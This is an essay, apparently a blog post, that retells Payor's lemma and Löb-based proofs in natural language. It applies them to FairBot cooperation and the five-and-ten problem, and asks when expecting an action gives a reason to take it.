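In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) lets x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is trustworthy, in a special sense, if □x → x is true, which means that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy.

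| Step | PA proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Truth table | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Step 1 | If it can verify that it will cooperate, it can verify that it is trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption of the lemma | If it can verify that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
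| 5 | □(□x → x) | Step 4 | It can verify that it is trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

Step 1 holds because a material conditional is true whenever its second part is. Step 2 holds because PA proves step 1, so it can turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.

These steps are easier to recognise as one's own because they are all about the group and what it would do, and nobody has to consider a sentence about its own provability. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, the proof also does not need the fact that □A implies □□A. It is shorter too. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

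People also state the assumption in ordinary life. A person may agree to join a rent strike if she can tell that the tenants are the sort of group that would go through with it. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens this to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay for a project if enough others promise too. Signing one is easier than giving money unconditionally.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures the difference in another way. To prove that two players cooperate, the author supposes that one defects and traces what the players would then have to consider possible until reaching a contradiction. The contradiction appears four levels down with the usual definition of FairBot and two levels down with a definition based on Payor's idea. The author describes the two-level case as "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done", and finds that their own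 thinking goes about this deep in problems like Newcomb's.

### A player who worries about betrayal

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* uses Payor's idea to describe the game from a player's point of view. To betray someone is to defect against them even though there is a proof that they will cooperate. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it, and otherwise defects. It can then reason as follows:

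1. Suppose I could prove that you were going to cooperate with me.
2. You can betray me only by defecting, so I could prove that you would not betray me.
3. By my own rule, I would then cooperate. So I never betray anyone.
4. You follow the same rule, so you will not betray me.
5. I have just proved this, so I cooperate.

This player behaves exactly like FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* reports that the two definitions are equivalent. Proving this requires Löb's theorem, but the player doesn't need the proof to reason this way. So the same behaviour can have one description that seems foreign to the player and another that the player could recognise. This is good evidence that proof search seems foreign partly because of how theorists present it.

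The familiar description does not cover everything the player does. A fair player should defect against a program that always defects, but PA can't prove that it will. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the program never betrays anyone, and the fair player would cooperate. A commenter on the post also found it odd to treat betrayal as entirely the opponent's choice, since I can be betrayed only if there is a proof that I will cooperate.

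People also have to cooperate without being certain of one another. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why Löb's theorem fails for degrees of belief. Someone can be nearly certain that her beliefs about the weather are accurate and still think rain is unlikely, whereas in PA, proving that a proof of rain would be correct is enough to prove that it will rain. Cooperation based on the theorem can also fail if the players use proof systems of different strengths, even if both systems are sound. Payor's lemma looks more promising for uncertain reasoners, but the post does not arrive at a general decision procedure based on it.

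### The two bills in the first person

If Critch's translation works for cooperation, it should also be possible to translate the proof that leads an agent to take five dollars instead of ten. The agent takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more. Let P again be "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". In the first person, the argument goes:

1. If I became convinced of P, I would take the five, because that is how I decide.
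2. I would then get 5, as P predicts.
3. I would not take the ten, so it would be true that if I take the ten, I get 0.
4. So if I became convinced of P, P would be true.
5. Now consider the thought "if this thought checks out, then P". If it checks out, so does P, and by step 4 P is true. The thought is therefore correct.
6. I have just checked it, so P is true, and I take the five.

A human chooser would object to step 3. She knows that leaving a ten-dollar bill on the table doesn't make it worthless, and the logician's "if" gives her no reason to think otherwise. She has less reason to object to steps 5 and 6, because the party guest and the hopeful member of the group reason the same way.

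It is possible to remove the strange conditional. P is equivalent to "I take the five", so the agent could reason directly about that:

1. If I became convinced that I was going to take the five, I would take it.
2. By the argument about the self-referential thought, I am therefore going to take the five.

The chooser would now object to step 1, since she would not take the five merely because she expected to. If she noticed that she was about to take it, she would wonder why and pick up the ten.

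Payor's lemma, whose assumption also holds for this agent, removes Ψ and makes the argument even easier to follow. The agent can reason, "I would take the five if I were sure that I was going to. I can see that this is true of me. So I take the five." But the agent still has no reason to prefer five dollars. A retelling can therefore help an argument pass the test of following without helping it pass the test of reasons.

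A person who noticed herself reasoning this way could reject the assumption. In a similar puzzle, Smullyan remarks that a visitor who reasoned himself into a contradiction would have good grounds to doubt what he had heard about the island. She could likewise decide that her rule for choosing must be a bad one. The agent can't do this, because the rule is its program.

### When an expectation is a reason

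The group and the agent with the two bills both rely on the assumption □c → c, that if c is provable, c will happen. One commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* thinks that being ready to act on this belief is a form of hope if c is desirable, but "harmful fatalism" if it is not, because the agent is then following destiny instead of choosing it.

This seems right about the five, but it can't be the whole difference. Someone who took the ten only because she expected to take it would get the better bill, but she would still have no reason for her choice. People can also act sensibly on expectations they dislike. The belief that there will be a run on a bank can be self-fulfilling and leave all the depositors worse off, but a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw their money still has good reason to withdraw hers.

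A better explanation is that the depositor's expectation affects what her own action is worth. The same is true of much ordinary cooperation. Suppose two people could move a heavy table. If both lift, each gains 10. If one lifts alone, that person loses 1, and anyone who doesn't lift gets nothing. If she thinks that the other person will lift with probability r, lifting is worth

10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1.

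Lifting is worth −0.45 at r = 0.05, so she should leave the table alone, but it is worth 8.90 at r = 0.9. Her confidence that they will both cooperate includes confidence that the other person will lift, which gives her a reason to lift too. But the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars however likely she is to take it, so she has to look elsewhere for a reason, like Velleman's traveller at the fork.

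The Prisoner's Dilemma is less straightforward, because a selfish player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better to defect. Expecting cooperation is therefore not enough to give that player a reason to cooperate. FairBot cooperates anyway, because its designer knew that other programs would read its code and might cooperate only if it did. The people in Critch's example cooperate because they want to do their share once they expect the others to. The proof has the same form in both cases, but the reason for cooperating comes from outside it.

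An expectation can matter in this way even when nobody else is involved. Someone may think a two-year language course is worth starting only if she expects to finish it. That expectation may help her begin, and beginning makes her more likely to finish. But she is predicting her later choices, which affect what enrolling today is worth. The agent with the two bills has no later choices to consider and predicts only the choice it is supposed to be making.
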